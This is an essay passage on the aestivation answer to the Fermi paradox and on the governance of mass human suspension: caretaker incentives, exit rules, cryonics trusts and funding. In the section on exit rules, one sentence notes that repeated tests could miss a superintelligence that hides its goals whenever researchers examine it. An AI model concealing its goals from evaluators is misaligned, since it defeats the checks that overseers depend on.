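Sleeping is pointless if another civilisation uses up the energy before the sleepers wake, according to the notes to an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The sleepers would therefore leave machines on guard to stop invaders and young civilisations from using up the territory's matter, for example by preventing them from launching self-replicating probes. The machines would also have to stop members of the sleepers' own civilisation from starting early.

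The machines would have to last for more than a trillion years, far longer than any human caretakers. Sandberg and Armstrong calculated that a system which keeps adding backup copies, at a slowly falling rate, has some chance of lasting for ever. Copies protect well against meteorites and cosmic rays, but not against a design fault they all share.

A rival civilisation would be a harder problem. Sandberg and colleagues expect that two mature civilisations would be almost equally strong when they met. The defender could threaten to destroy its own resources so that an invader would gain nothing. A reader commenting on *Hidden universal expansion*, a post by one of the paper's authors, objected that this would suit an invader who only wanted to eliminate a future competitor. The guards would have to hold the border for about 100 billion years, until the expansion of the universe carries clusters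 of galaxies out of each other's reach.

### What astronomers should see

If the sleepers are saving resources, their machines should prevent any loss that costs more than preventing it would. Starlight is not such a loss, because a typical star gives off only about 0.07% of its mass as energy over its lifetime. Other losses are more serious, and preventing them would change what we see:

- About 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars ends up in black holes when the heaviest stars collapse. Machines could add dust to gas clouds so that they broke up into smaller stars, but such galaxies would have unusually few heavy blue-white stars.
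- Colliding galaxies throw gas, stars and dark matter into empty space. Steering a galaxy out of the way would use up at least 3.5% of its mass. More than 95% of that mass is dark matter, so machines that could burn only ordinary matter would need nearly all of it. If they could burn dark matter too, the manoeuvre might be worthwhile, and for a billion years it would shine as brightly as 500 trillion suns.
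- The expansion of the universe carries most galaxies out of reach. By hauling matter inwards first, a civilisation could increase a supercluster's supply up to about 2,700 times, with exhaust that would be very easy to see.

Astronomers have seen no sign that anyone is moving galaxies or drawing matter inwards. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that no civilisation in the part of the universe we have surveyed is trying to gather as much mass and energy as possible in one place. Their hypothesis could still hold for dormant civilisations that are content with a local supply, or that spread widely and don't mind if their parts lose contact with each other.

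That rescue is weak, because it saves the hypothesis by choosing goals for the sleepers that would leave no trace. The aestivation paper's own co-author concedes in *Hidden universal expansion* that even a sleeping civilisation should have machines collecting gas and keeping stars from drifting out of galaxies. A related difficulty comes up in a forum discussion that shares the paper's title, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. If the losses from burning stars are too small to bother the sleepers, they have little reason to stop an impatient neighbour from using the starlight now, and we could see that neighbour.

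### The reply: no need to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, find a more basic mistake. Bennett is the physicist who described reversible computing, Robin Hanson is an economist and Jess Riedel is a physicist. They argue that a computer uses up *negentropy*, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum, rather than energy. Erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy at any temperature. The temperature of space matters only to a civilisation that dumps its entropy there.

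Sandberg and Ćirković describe a possible store of negentropy of this kind in *The Aestivation hypothesis*, a Q&A they wrote before the reply appeared. A civilisation with a huge memory full of zeros could swap each unwanted bit for a zero until the zeros ran out. They accept that natural stores of negentropy would make aestivation "pointless", but say that nobody knows of any.

Bennett and colleagues answer that today's universe is full of them, because a hot object near a cold one will do. An engine running on the temperature difference can power a machine that moves entropy out of a computer's memory and into the cold object. This can continue until both objects are at the same temperature. If the engine wastes nothing, the number of bits it can erase is

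N = (S_max - S) / (k·ln 2)

where S is the total entropy of the two objects at the start and S_max is their entropy once their temperatures are equal. The temperature of space doesn't appear in the formula, so it makes no difference when the civilisation does the work. In Hanson's *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a plain-language version of the argument, he writes that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

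Sleeping, on the other hand, does have a penalty, because the heat flowing from every unattended star into cold space permanently destroys negentropy. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to go dormant before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it.

Both sides already knew the argument. In a mailing-list exchange titled *for the fermi paradox fans*, Sandberg (2014) had asked Hanson whether making a bit of negentropy doesn't use kT·ln 2 of energy at the current temperature. Hanson replied that energy is conserved, so nobody ever really uses it up. Sandberg confirmed to the three authors that they had summarised his argument fairly. Their reply is convincing for the universe as it is now. A civilisation would have to make negentropy only if it had none, and the stars provide it because they are much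 hotter than the space around them.

### When waiting would still pay

Once all the matter is at a single temperature, the only difference left to use is the one between that matter and the cooling background. Bennett and colleagues show that patience then pays. If matter with heat capacity C starts at temperature T_R and the background has fallen to T, the number of bits a civilisation can erase is

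N = C/(k·ln 2) × (T_R/T - 1 - ln(T_R/T))

Suppose the background temperature eventually falls to 1/128 of the matter's temperature. A civilisation that waits until then can erase about 122 units, where one unit is C/(k·ln 2) bits. A civilisation that uses up the temperature difference each time the background temperature halves can erase only about 0.31 units each time, or 2.1 over all seven halvings. Waiting therefore allows 57 times as much erasure.

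Even at this stage, a civilisation could put off the wait by building large insulated containers and trapping some of the background radiation in them. It could dump entropy into the trapped radiation without losing track of it, so it could reverse the process later. It would have to wait only when it had no matter left for more containers. Cooling therefore gives a civilisation another reason to take as much matter as possible first.

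So a civilisation might still aestivate as the last stage of its history, but aestivation doesn't explain well why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A civilisation that first took control of every star within reach would be much easier to notice than one that went dormant immediately.

An advanced civilisation might also do very little in any one century, because each step of a computation wastes less negentropy if it takes longer. Hanson thinks it should still start as soon as possible, and that defending itself would require substantial activity.

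Bennett and colleagues leave open what happens in the very distant future. Their model omits much of real cosmology, including the limited number of particles of light available to carry entropy away, and they say this could undermine both sides' conclusions. They also doubt whether the incentive to wait would survive in a more realistic model. Sandberg never thought aestivation was the most likely answer to the Fermi question. He thinks it more probable that aliens don't exist or are very far away.

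### Conditions for a useful sleep

In both papers, dormancy depends on conditions improving without anyone's effort. Space cools and impact winters end on their own, but progress in AI safety takes work.

The sleepers' resources must also still be there when they wake. Sandberg and colleagues worry mainly about theft, while Bennett and colleagues add that untended resources can run down. People hibernating through an impact winter would face both problems on a smaller scale, since others could raid their grain stores and the grain could rot.

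## Who decides, who stays awake and who wakes the sleepers

In the aestivation hypothesis, dormant civilisations would leave machines to keep watch, but suspended people would probably have to trust other people, whom they could not monitor or dismiss. Nobody seems to have published rules for governing a sleeping population. The closest work comes from cryonics organisations, which have written rules for looking after a few hundred customers who have died, and from philosophers who ask whether doctors may preserve patients before they die.

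### Who may decide for a population

Doctors normally need a patient's consent, and a volunteer in a medical trial can withdraw at any time, but a sleeper can't. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, argues that people can't judge beforehand whether life in the distant future would be good for them, because living there would probably change what they want. He compares them to someone in 400 BCE trying to judge life in the United States today. His argument concerns people revived after legal death, but it also applies to anyone who sleeps for a century, though much less to someone who sleeps for eight months.

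How many people must agree depends on the threat. In the earlier impact-winter example, harvests fell by half and everyone hibernated for eight months of the year. If 10% of people refused to hibernate, the others would have to hibernate for almost nine months (an illustrative calculation). A government could therefore respect those refusals and still feed everyone.

Refusals matter more when people cause the danger, because those most determined to build a forbidden technology have the most reason to stay awake. But even people who support a mass suspension might not volunteer, since anyone who stayed awake while nearly everyone else slept would enjoy a safer world without taking the risks of suspension. Governments solve similar problems with compulsory taxes, but compulsory suspension could kill people. If it killed 1% of those suspended, as in the earlier example, suspending 99% of humanity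 would kill 79 million people. A majority vote is a weak justification for forcing that risk on someone who has refused it.

Pressure can also take milder forms. Pascal's white paper for the Cryonics Society, *Cryopreservation and Crisis*, concedes that families or insurers might push patients towards preservation because it costs less than care. In *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* (2017), Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg argue that dying patients who choose early preservation are not being coerced, since nobody rewards them for it and they have no better option. That defence doesn't apply to a whole population, because a government can remove the better options. It could make sleeping the only sensible choice by cutting the rations of people who stay awake.

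Children can't consent. Parents accept risky treatment on their behalf, but usually only when the child is ill. A healthy child would have to be suspended with the family or grow up without it, and either could do serious harm.

The caretakers' descendants would have a similar complaint. The longest wait in the earlier table on mass suspension was 464 years, or about 15 generations, so almost everyone who guarded the sleepers would have been born into the job.

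### Does suspending a living person count as killing?

Minerva and Sandberg use the word *cryothanasia* for ending a dying patient's life early to preserve the patient. Thomas Donaldson, who had a brain tumour, sued California's attorney general in 1990 for the right to enter storage before the tumour destroyed his brain. The court found that he had no constitutional right to an assisted death. His cancer then went into remission and he did not enter storage until 2006, so he could have lost 16 years of life if he had won the case.

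Kim Suozzi was diagnosed with brain cancer at 22. She stopped eating and drinking to bring on her death, which took 11 days, and entered storage in early 2013. Minerva and Sandberg point out that refusing food and drink distresses patients and may damage the bodies they are trying to preserve.

Defenders of cryothanasia argue that it escapes the usual objections to euthanasia because the doctor intends to pause a life rather than end it. If pausing a life were wrong in itself, they reason, medically induced comas and hypothermic circulatory arrest would be wrong too. But surgeons know that they can revive a patient after circulatory arrest. No one has revived a cryopreserved person, so a court would probably conclude that the doctor had stopped the patient's heart for good.

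The first successful revival would change whether preserved people count as dead. Definitions of death generally require it to be irreversible, so a person whom doctors could reliably revive would not have died. A preservation procedure that might have counted as homicide before that revival might then count as medicine.

Minerva and Sandberg also propose a rule that early preservation is rational only if the chance of revival is greater than the healthy years a patient gives up divided by the healthy years revival would bring. For a 1% chance of ten more years, a patient could reasonably give up a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. They say a 1% chance of 80 more years would justify giving up at most eight years, but by their own rule the limit is 0.8 years, or about ten months.

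The correction matters for healthy people, who have far more than ten months to lose. Optimists could avoid the limit by assuming a better chance of revival or a much longer life afterwards. Minerva and Sandberg reply that staying alive is probably a safer way to reach the future.

Someone who sleeps through a catastrophe is trying to survive it, not to gain extra years, so suspension makes sense only if it is less likely to kill them than the threat is. For illustration, if the procedure carried a 1% risk of death and storage losses were 0.1% a year, 46 years of suspension would carry a risk of about 5.5%. That risk could be worth taking in a severe famine, but not against a hostile superintelligence.

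### What the caretakers stand to gain

Economists call it a *principal-agent problem* when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose actions the principal can't fully see. Employers deal with it by inspecting the work, paying for results, and dismissing or suing people who cheat. Sleepers can do none of this until somebody wakes them, and the caretakers control when that happens.

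Suppose there are 99 sleepers for every caretaker, and that having the world to themselves gives each caretaker benefits in land, houses and power worth a year's income every year. If caretakers discount the future by 3% a year, keeping those benefits for ever is worth 1/0.03, or about 33 years' income. A larger reward would persuade them to wake everyone, and each sleeper would need to contribute only about four months' income.

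The sleepers would have enough to reward the caretakers, but their promise to do so would be hard to trust. Once awake, they would outnumber the caretakers 99 to 1, and nobody could force them to keep their word. They might also want to punish caretakers who had waited too long to wake them, so caretakers who had overstayed by a decade would have a reason to overstay by another. Promising an amnesty might reduce the caretakers' fear of punishment, but the sleepers could break that promise too.

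Caretakers might also find the work a burden. If each had to look after 99 people and gained little from it, they might wake the sleepers too early or stop maintaining the equipment. A good arrangement has to guard against neglect as well as abuse of power.

### Remedies and their weak points

Rotating shifts would give caretakers a stake in the sleepers' safety, since they would soon be sleeping themselves. If 1% of people were awake at any time and everyone served once, each shift would last about five and a half months in a 46-year wait, or over four and a half years in a 464-year one. Five and a half months is too short to learn to run a hospital or a chip factory. People who slept both before and after their shift would face the risks of entering and leaving suspension twice. Caretakers on any shift could also refuse to hand over, so shifts should overlap, with only a few people leaving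 at a time.

Another safeguard is to draw the sleepers from every family, nation and class, so that any caretakers who neglected them would harm their own relatives. Alcor does something like this on a small scale. Under Alcor's Patient Care Trust Agreement (1997), five trustees control the money for storing its customers, whom it calls patients. All five must have arranged their own preservation, and at least three must be relatives of a stored patient or have been close to one. They are unpaid and serve staggered five-year terms.

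Family ties weaken with time. Alcor's agreement already allows up to two temporary trustees with no personal connection to a patient, in case there are too few relatives. New patients keep bringing new relatives to Alcor, but no new patients would follow a mass suspension. After a few generations, the caretakers would know the sleepers only as distant ancestors.

Dividing power also helps. In 2017 Alcor adopted rules for a second trust that holds most of the investments and whose trustees choose their own successors (Alcor, 2017). Spending its research reserve requires 80% support from both sets of trustees and from either Alcor's research committee or its board. But Alcor's directors fill three of the five seats on the second trust and elect all the trustees of the first, so the arrangement protects patients better from a reckless spender than from a change in Alcor's aims.

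Having several independent sites would make it less likely that nobody ever wakes, but more likely that some sleepers wake too early. As an illustration, if each of five independent sites had a 30% chance of wrongly keeping its sleepers under for ever, the chance that all five did so would be 0.24%. If each also had a 30% chance of waking its sleepers too early, the chance that at least one did so would be 83%. Requiring three of the five to agree would make the chance of each error about 16%, provided that the sites obeyed the vote.

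Having more sites is an advantage in an impact winter, because a site that woke too early would mostly harm its own sleepers. But it may be a danger during a halt to superintelligence development, because a single site that resumed the work could endanger everyone.

With automatic waking, the sleepers would wake on a set date unless the caretakers renewed the suspension, so a lazy or divided group couldn't keep them asleep by doing nothing. A dishonest group could still tamper with the timer, as someone does in *Marooned in Realtime*. Automatic waking also works only if people can wake without help. Hibernating animals can, but a cryopreserved person would need expert rewarming, and a tank that warmed up unattended would kill everyone in it.

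Lantin's "diplomats from the past" suggest a further check. He would vet these volunteers for loyalty and independence, and give them secure archives and messages from former colleagues each time they woke. Caretakers could instead wake 1,000 sleepers chosen by lot every ten years to inspect the stores and vote on whether to continue.

Waking a sample would also test the equipment. If all 1,000 woke in good health, that would suggest a death rate below about 0.23%, because at any higher rate the chance of that result would be less than one in ten, the standard used earlier. The caretakers could still deceive the people they woke about the outside world, but they would have to fool a new group every decade.

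### When to wake everyone

If an exit condition fails, the sleepers may wake while the danger remains, or never wake even though it has passed. Measures that prevent one error tend to make the other more likely.

A fixed waking date works well only when people know how long the danger will last. Suppose the danger has the same chance of ending in each year that it persists, and lasts 40 years on average. If everyone woke after 40 years, there would be a 37% chance that the danger was still there. Reducing that chance to 5% would mean waiting about 120 years, and the sleepers would spend an average of 82 of those years suspended after the danger had ended (illustrative calculations).

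An evidence test can end the wait sooner, but repeating the test creates more chances for error. If a yearly test has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting that the danger is over, the chance of at least one false all-clear in 46 years is about 60%. Requiring two all-clears in a row would reduce that to about 2%, if the errors are independent. Once the danger has passed, the extra requirement delays waking by only about 15 months if each test has a 90% chance of detecting the change.

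Repeating a test doesn't help if it misses the same thing every time. The king's forecasts in *The Three-Body Problem* have this flaw, and so would tests of a superintelligence that hides its goals whenever researchers examine it.

The people awake could vote instead. They can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when the sleep began, but they also have interests of their own.

| Exit rule | How people might wake too early | How they might never wake | Best suited to |
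|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The danger lasts longer than expected | The caretakers ignore the date | Dangers with a known timetable, such as cobalt-60 fallout |
| Evidence test | The test has a blind spot, or gives a false all-clear in one of many trials | The standard demands proof that nobody can supply | Dangers that people can measure, such as darkness after an impact |
| Vote of those awake | Caring for the sleepers is a burden, or people have forgotten the danger | Those awake benefit from having fewer people around | Unforeseen changes that need judgement |

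Combining the three rules can offset the weaknesses of each. Caretakers could apply an evidence test at several sites and wake the sleepers after two successive all-clears. If the sleepers hadn't been woken by a set date, continuing the sleep would require a vote that included a random sample of them, woken to take part. Those voters would still face a hard choice if the evidence was poor, but the wait could not continue merely because nobody had decided to end it.

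### Judges from another generation

After a century, nobody who wrote the exit condition would be awake to explain it. People born during the wait could decide in good faith that a word like "safe" means less, or more, than the founders intended. A measurable condition, such as a certain amount of sunlight reaching the ground, could keep its original meaning.

Alcor's agreement has the same problem. Its trust must keep patients in storage until medicine can make them "legally alive, functional, and independent", and the trust's purpose can never change. But Alcor, or any successor organisation, decides when revival has become feasible, and the agreement sets no date or scientific test for that decision.

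It does allow for changes that its founders could not predict. Other parts can change if every trustee and every Alcor director agrees. Requiring unanimity protects patients from a scheming majority, but it can also block a necessary change. For illustration, if five trustees and seven directors each had a 95% chance of supporting a sensible change, it would pass only 54% of the time. The second trust's operating rules require four-fifths of each board instead.

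Founders who woke at intervals, like Lantin's diplomats, could testify well about the original bargain but would be poorly placed to judge what people had learned since. A court of founders and people born later would have some protection against each group's ignorance. It would also need the caretakers to be willing to enforce its rulings, since no one else could.

### Paying for centuries of care

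The earliest cryonics organisations failed at storage within a few years. They relied on relatives to pay for refrigeration, and most families stopped paying after a year or two, according to Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*. The Cryonics Society of California preserved the first person, James Bedford, in 1967. It ran out of money, and all its patients thawed except Bedford, who remains in storage. Song has a stake in this history because she runs Nectome, a brain-preservation company.

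By 1979 the society's storage site at Chatsworth had failed. The newsletter Cryonics reported that relatives sued over several patients the society had not maintained, and that a Los Angeles court closed the case in June 1981 with awards of $928,594 against a mortician and Robert Nelson, who had run the society. One daughter won almost $65,000 because Nelson had failed to keep her father in storage.

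Relatives can also end storage deliberately. Cryonics (1983) describes how one family sued a company in California to recover the body of Samuel Berkowitz. The two sides settled, with the company returning the body and forgiving the unpaid bills. The family put him in formaldehyde and buried him in a concrete vault.

Later organisations asked for the money in advance, as many graveyards do, and paid for care from the investment returns. This has worked much better, but an organisation can easily spend too much of its fund. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* (2011) reports that by 2010 the organisation was spending 5% of its care fund each year. As an illustration, if investments earned 3% a year more than inflation and spending rose only with inflation, the fund would be empty in 31 years.

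In 2011 Alcor's 944 members had arranged $19.4 million less than their preservation would cost at that year's prices, because Alcor had promised existing members that they could keep their membership when prices rose. An unexpected bequest had doubled the care fund in late 2010, which brought yearly spending down to 2.5% of the fund. Alcor's directors acknowledged that they could not count on another such bequest and proposed yearly charges for members whose funding had fallen short.

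By 2022 the fund had grown to about $17.3 million for 248 patients, according to *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival*. Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* calls the fund "very healthy", but adds that Alcor has struggled to cover the costs of its ordinary operations. To help cover them, Alcor has an endowment that pays out an average of 2% of its assets a year.

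A fund that can spend only 2% of its money each year must hold 50 times the yearly cost of care. A 1990 article doubled this for safety, which produced the rule of 100 times the yearly cost. Nectome uses the same multiple. A critic took this to mean that it would store people for only 100 years, which might be too short if governments paused AI. Nectome replied that the money is an endowment meant to last indefinitely.

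Either could be right, depending on the investments. If returns only match the growth in storage costs, the money lasts 100 years. If they exceed that growth by one percentage point a year, it lasts forever, and if they fall short by one point, it runs out after about 69 years (illustrative calculations). No fund can guarantee that its returns will keep up with costs for centuries.

Endowments would help much less in a mass suspension. Investment returns come from other people's work, and a trust can buy liquid nitrogen only if somebody is making it. If 99% of people were asleep, the remaining 1% would have to do all the work, however much money the sleepers had saved.

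Other institutions that plan for centuries try not to depend on people. American rules for certain nuclear waste repositories forbid planners to assume that guards or maintenance will contribute to safety for more than 100 years after closure. After that, rock and seals have to hold the waste. Sleepers, unlike waste, eventually need somebody to open the store and get them out alive.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which opened in 2008, is a closer comparison. It stores duplicate seeds inside a frozen mountain, where permafrost would slow the warming if the cooling failed. In 2015 researchers who had lost access to their seed bank in Aleppo during Syria's civil war withdrew their duplicates and began growing them elsewhere. In 2016 meltwater entered the access tunnel but didn't reach the seeds. The vault was designed to last for centuries, but Norway had to make the tunnel watertight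 less than a decade after the vault opened.

Caretakers sometimes behave far better than one would predict from their incentives. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, several scientists at the city's seed collection starved to death rather than eat the samples. They had chosen that work and believed in it, whereas a caretaker born ten generations into a suspension might do neither.

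### Property, votes and legal death

Cryonics patients are legally dead. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Terms and Conditions* treats them as human remains, though members can name people or organisations who may be willing to take over their care. Since the dead can't benefit from a trust, Alcor's agreement makes Alcor the beneficiary, acting for the patients. If Alcor neglected them, it would be poorly placed to complain about its own conduct. Relatives sued over Chatsworth, but a patient stored for a century may have no relatives who care enough to sue.

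Minerva and Sandberg think revived people could recover their legal status, as people do when they return after a court has declared them dead. This seems reasonable if only a few people are revived. Returning their property would be harder, because heirs would have inherited it long before and perhaps sold it.

A person in reversible suspension would presumably still be legally alive, like a patient in a coma, and could keep property through a guardian. If a sleeper's savings earned 2% a year above inflation, for example, the savings would grow about 2.5-fold in 46 years and almost 10,000-fold in 464. Caretakers couldn't pay the sleepers that much, and would have a strong reason not to wake them. To avoid this, the sleepers' claims would probably have to stop growing, or the caretakers would have to own what they built during the wait.

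If guardians voted on the sleepers' behalf, they would control 99% of the votes and could overrule everyone awake. But without any votes, the sleepers would have no way to stop the caretakers from changing the exit condition, taking their property or declaring them dead. A constitution could leave everyday government to the people awake while forbidding them to change a few rules that protect the sleepers, although the judges enforcing it would have to come from among the caretakers.

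The sleepers' privacy would need protection too. Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* reports that Nectome asked Sandberg to set up an ethics board, whose questions included what to do if a government demanded access to a preserved person's memories. No one can read such memories today, but if that became possible, a sleeper could not refuse the search or hire a lawyer.

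### Leaving moral conflicts to later generations

Pascal favors cryopreservation partly because it lets people postpone decisions. He proposes "a pragmatic politics of postponement" for conflicts in which neither side can accept defeat. He suggests replacing abortion with storing embryos for later adoption, and euthanasia with suspending patients until doctors can cure them. He borrows Edmund Burke's idea of society as a contract between the living, the dead and the unborn, and would leave the disputes to future people who may be better able to settle them.

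The abortion proposal depends on removing an embryo from an established pregnancy and storing it alive, which nobody can do. The embryos that clinics freeze are created in a laboratory, before any pregnancy begins. Pascal admits that preserving a fetus late in pregnancy is speculative, but treats the earlier stages as a solved problem.

Even with perfect technology, postponement would leave later people with the original disagreement and a growing store of embryos to maintain. They would have to decide who may use the embryos, who pays for them, and whether anyone may ever discard them. A woman who didn't want to become a genetic parent would still be in conflict with someone who wanted the embryo to be born.

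Pascal asks whether future generations "can be compelled to revive those banked", and thinks the law can handle such questions. But today's lawmakers can't bind their successors for long. He also suggests releasing stored embryos when a country's birth rate falls too low. A similar rule for suspended people would wake them when others needed them, even if it was a bad time for them to wake.

There is a strong case that later generations owe revival to people who were suspended alive, because never waking them would deprive them of the rest of their lives. The case is stronger if the sleepers gave up food, land or houses for those who stayed awake. The duty to people preserved after legal death is weaker, because their contemporaries made the promise to revive them and later generations may have gained nothing from it.

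Keeping the promise could also become a heavy burden on the caretakers. As an illustration, if 80 million people stayed awake and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would number about 8 billion after 464 years. Waking the sleepers would then double the world's population. To leave room for people they had never met, the caretakers would have to limit the size of their own families for centuries.

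Waking someone can also harm them. Story describes "Trap Situations", in which life is no longer worth living but the person has no way to end it. In one of his examples, a company runs a revived mind in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed and won't let it leave, so 50 years outside feel like 500,000 years of boredom. He claims only that nobody can rule this out for a person who has no control over who wakes them, not that it is likely.

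Advance instructions offer some protection. Nectome records what its clients want if it is about to lose control of their remains, and says that about half would choose cremation while the others want to stay preserved no matter what. Sleepers could leave similar instructions about the conditions under which they would not want to be woken, but they would still depend on their caretakers to follow them.
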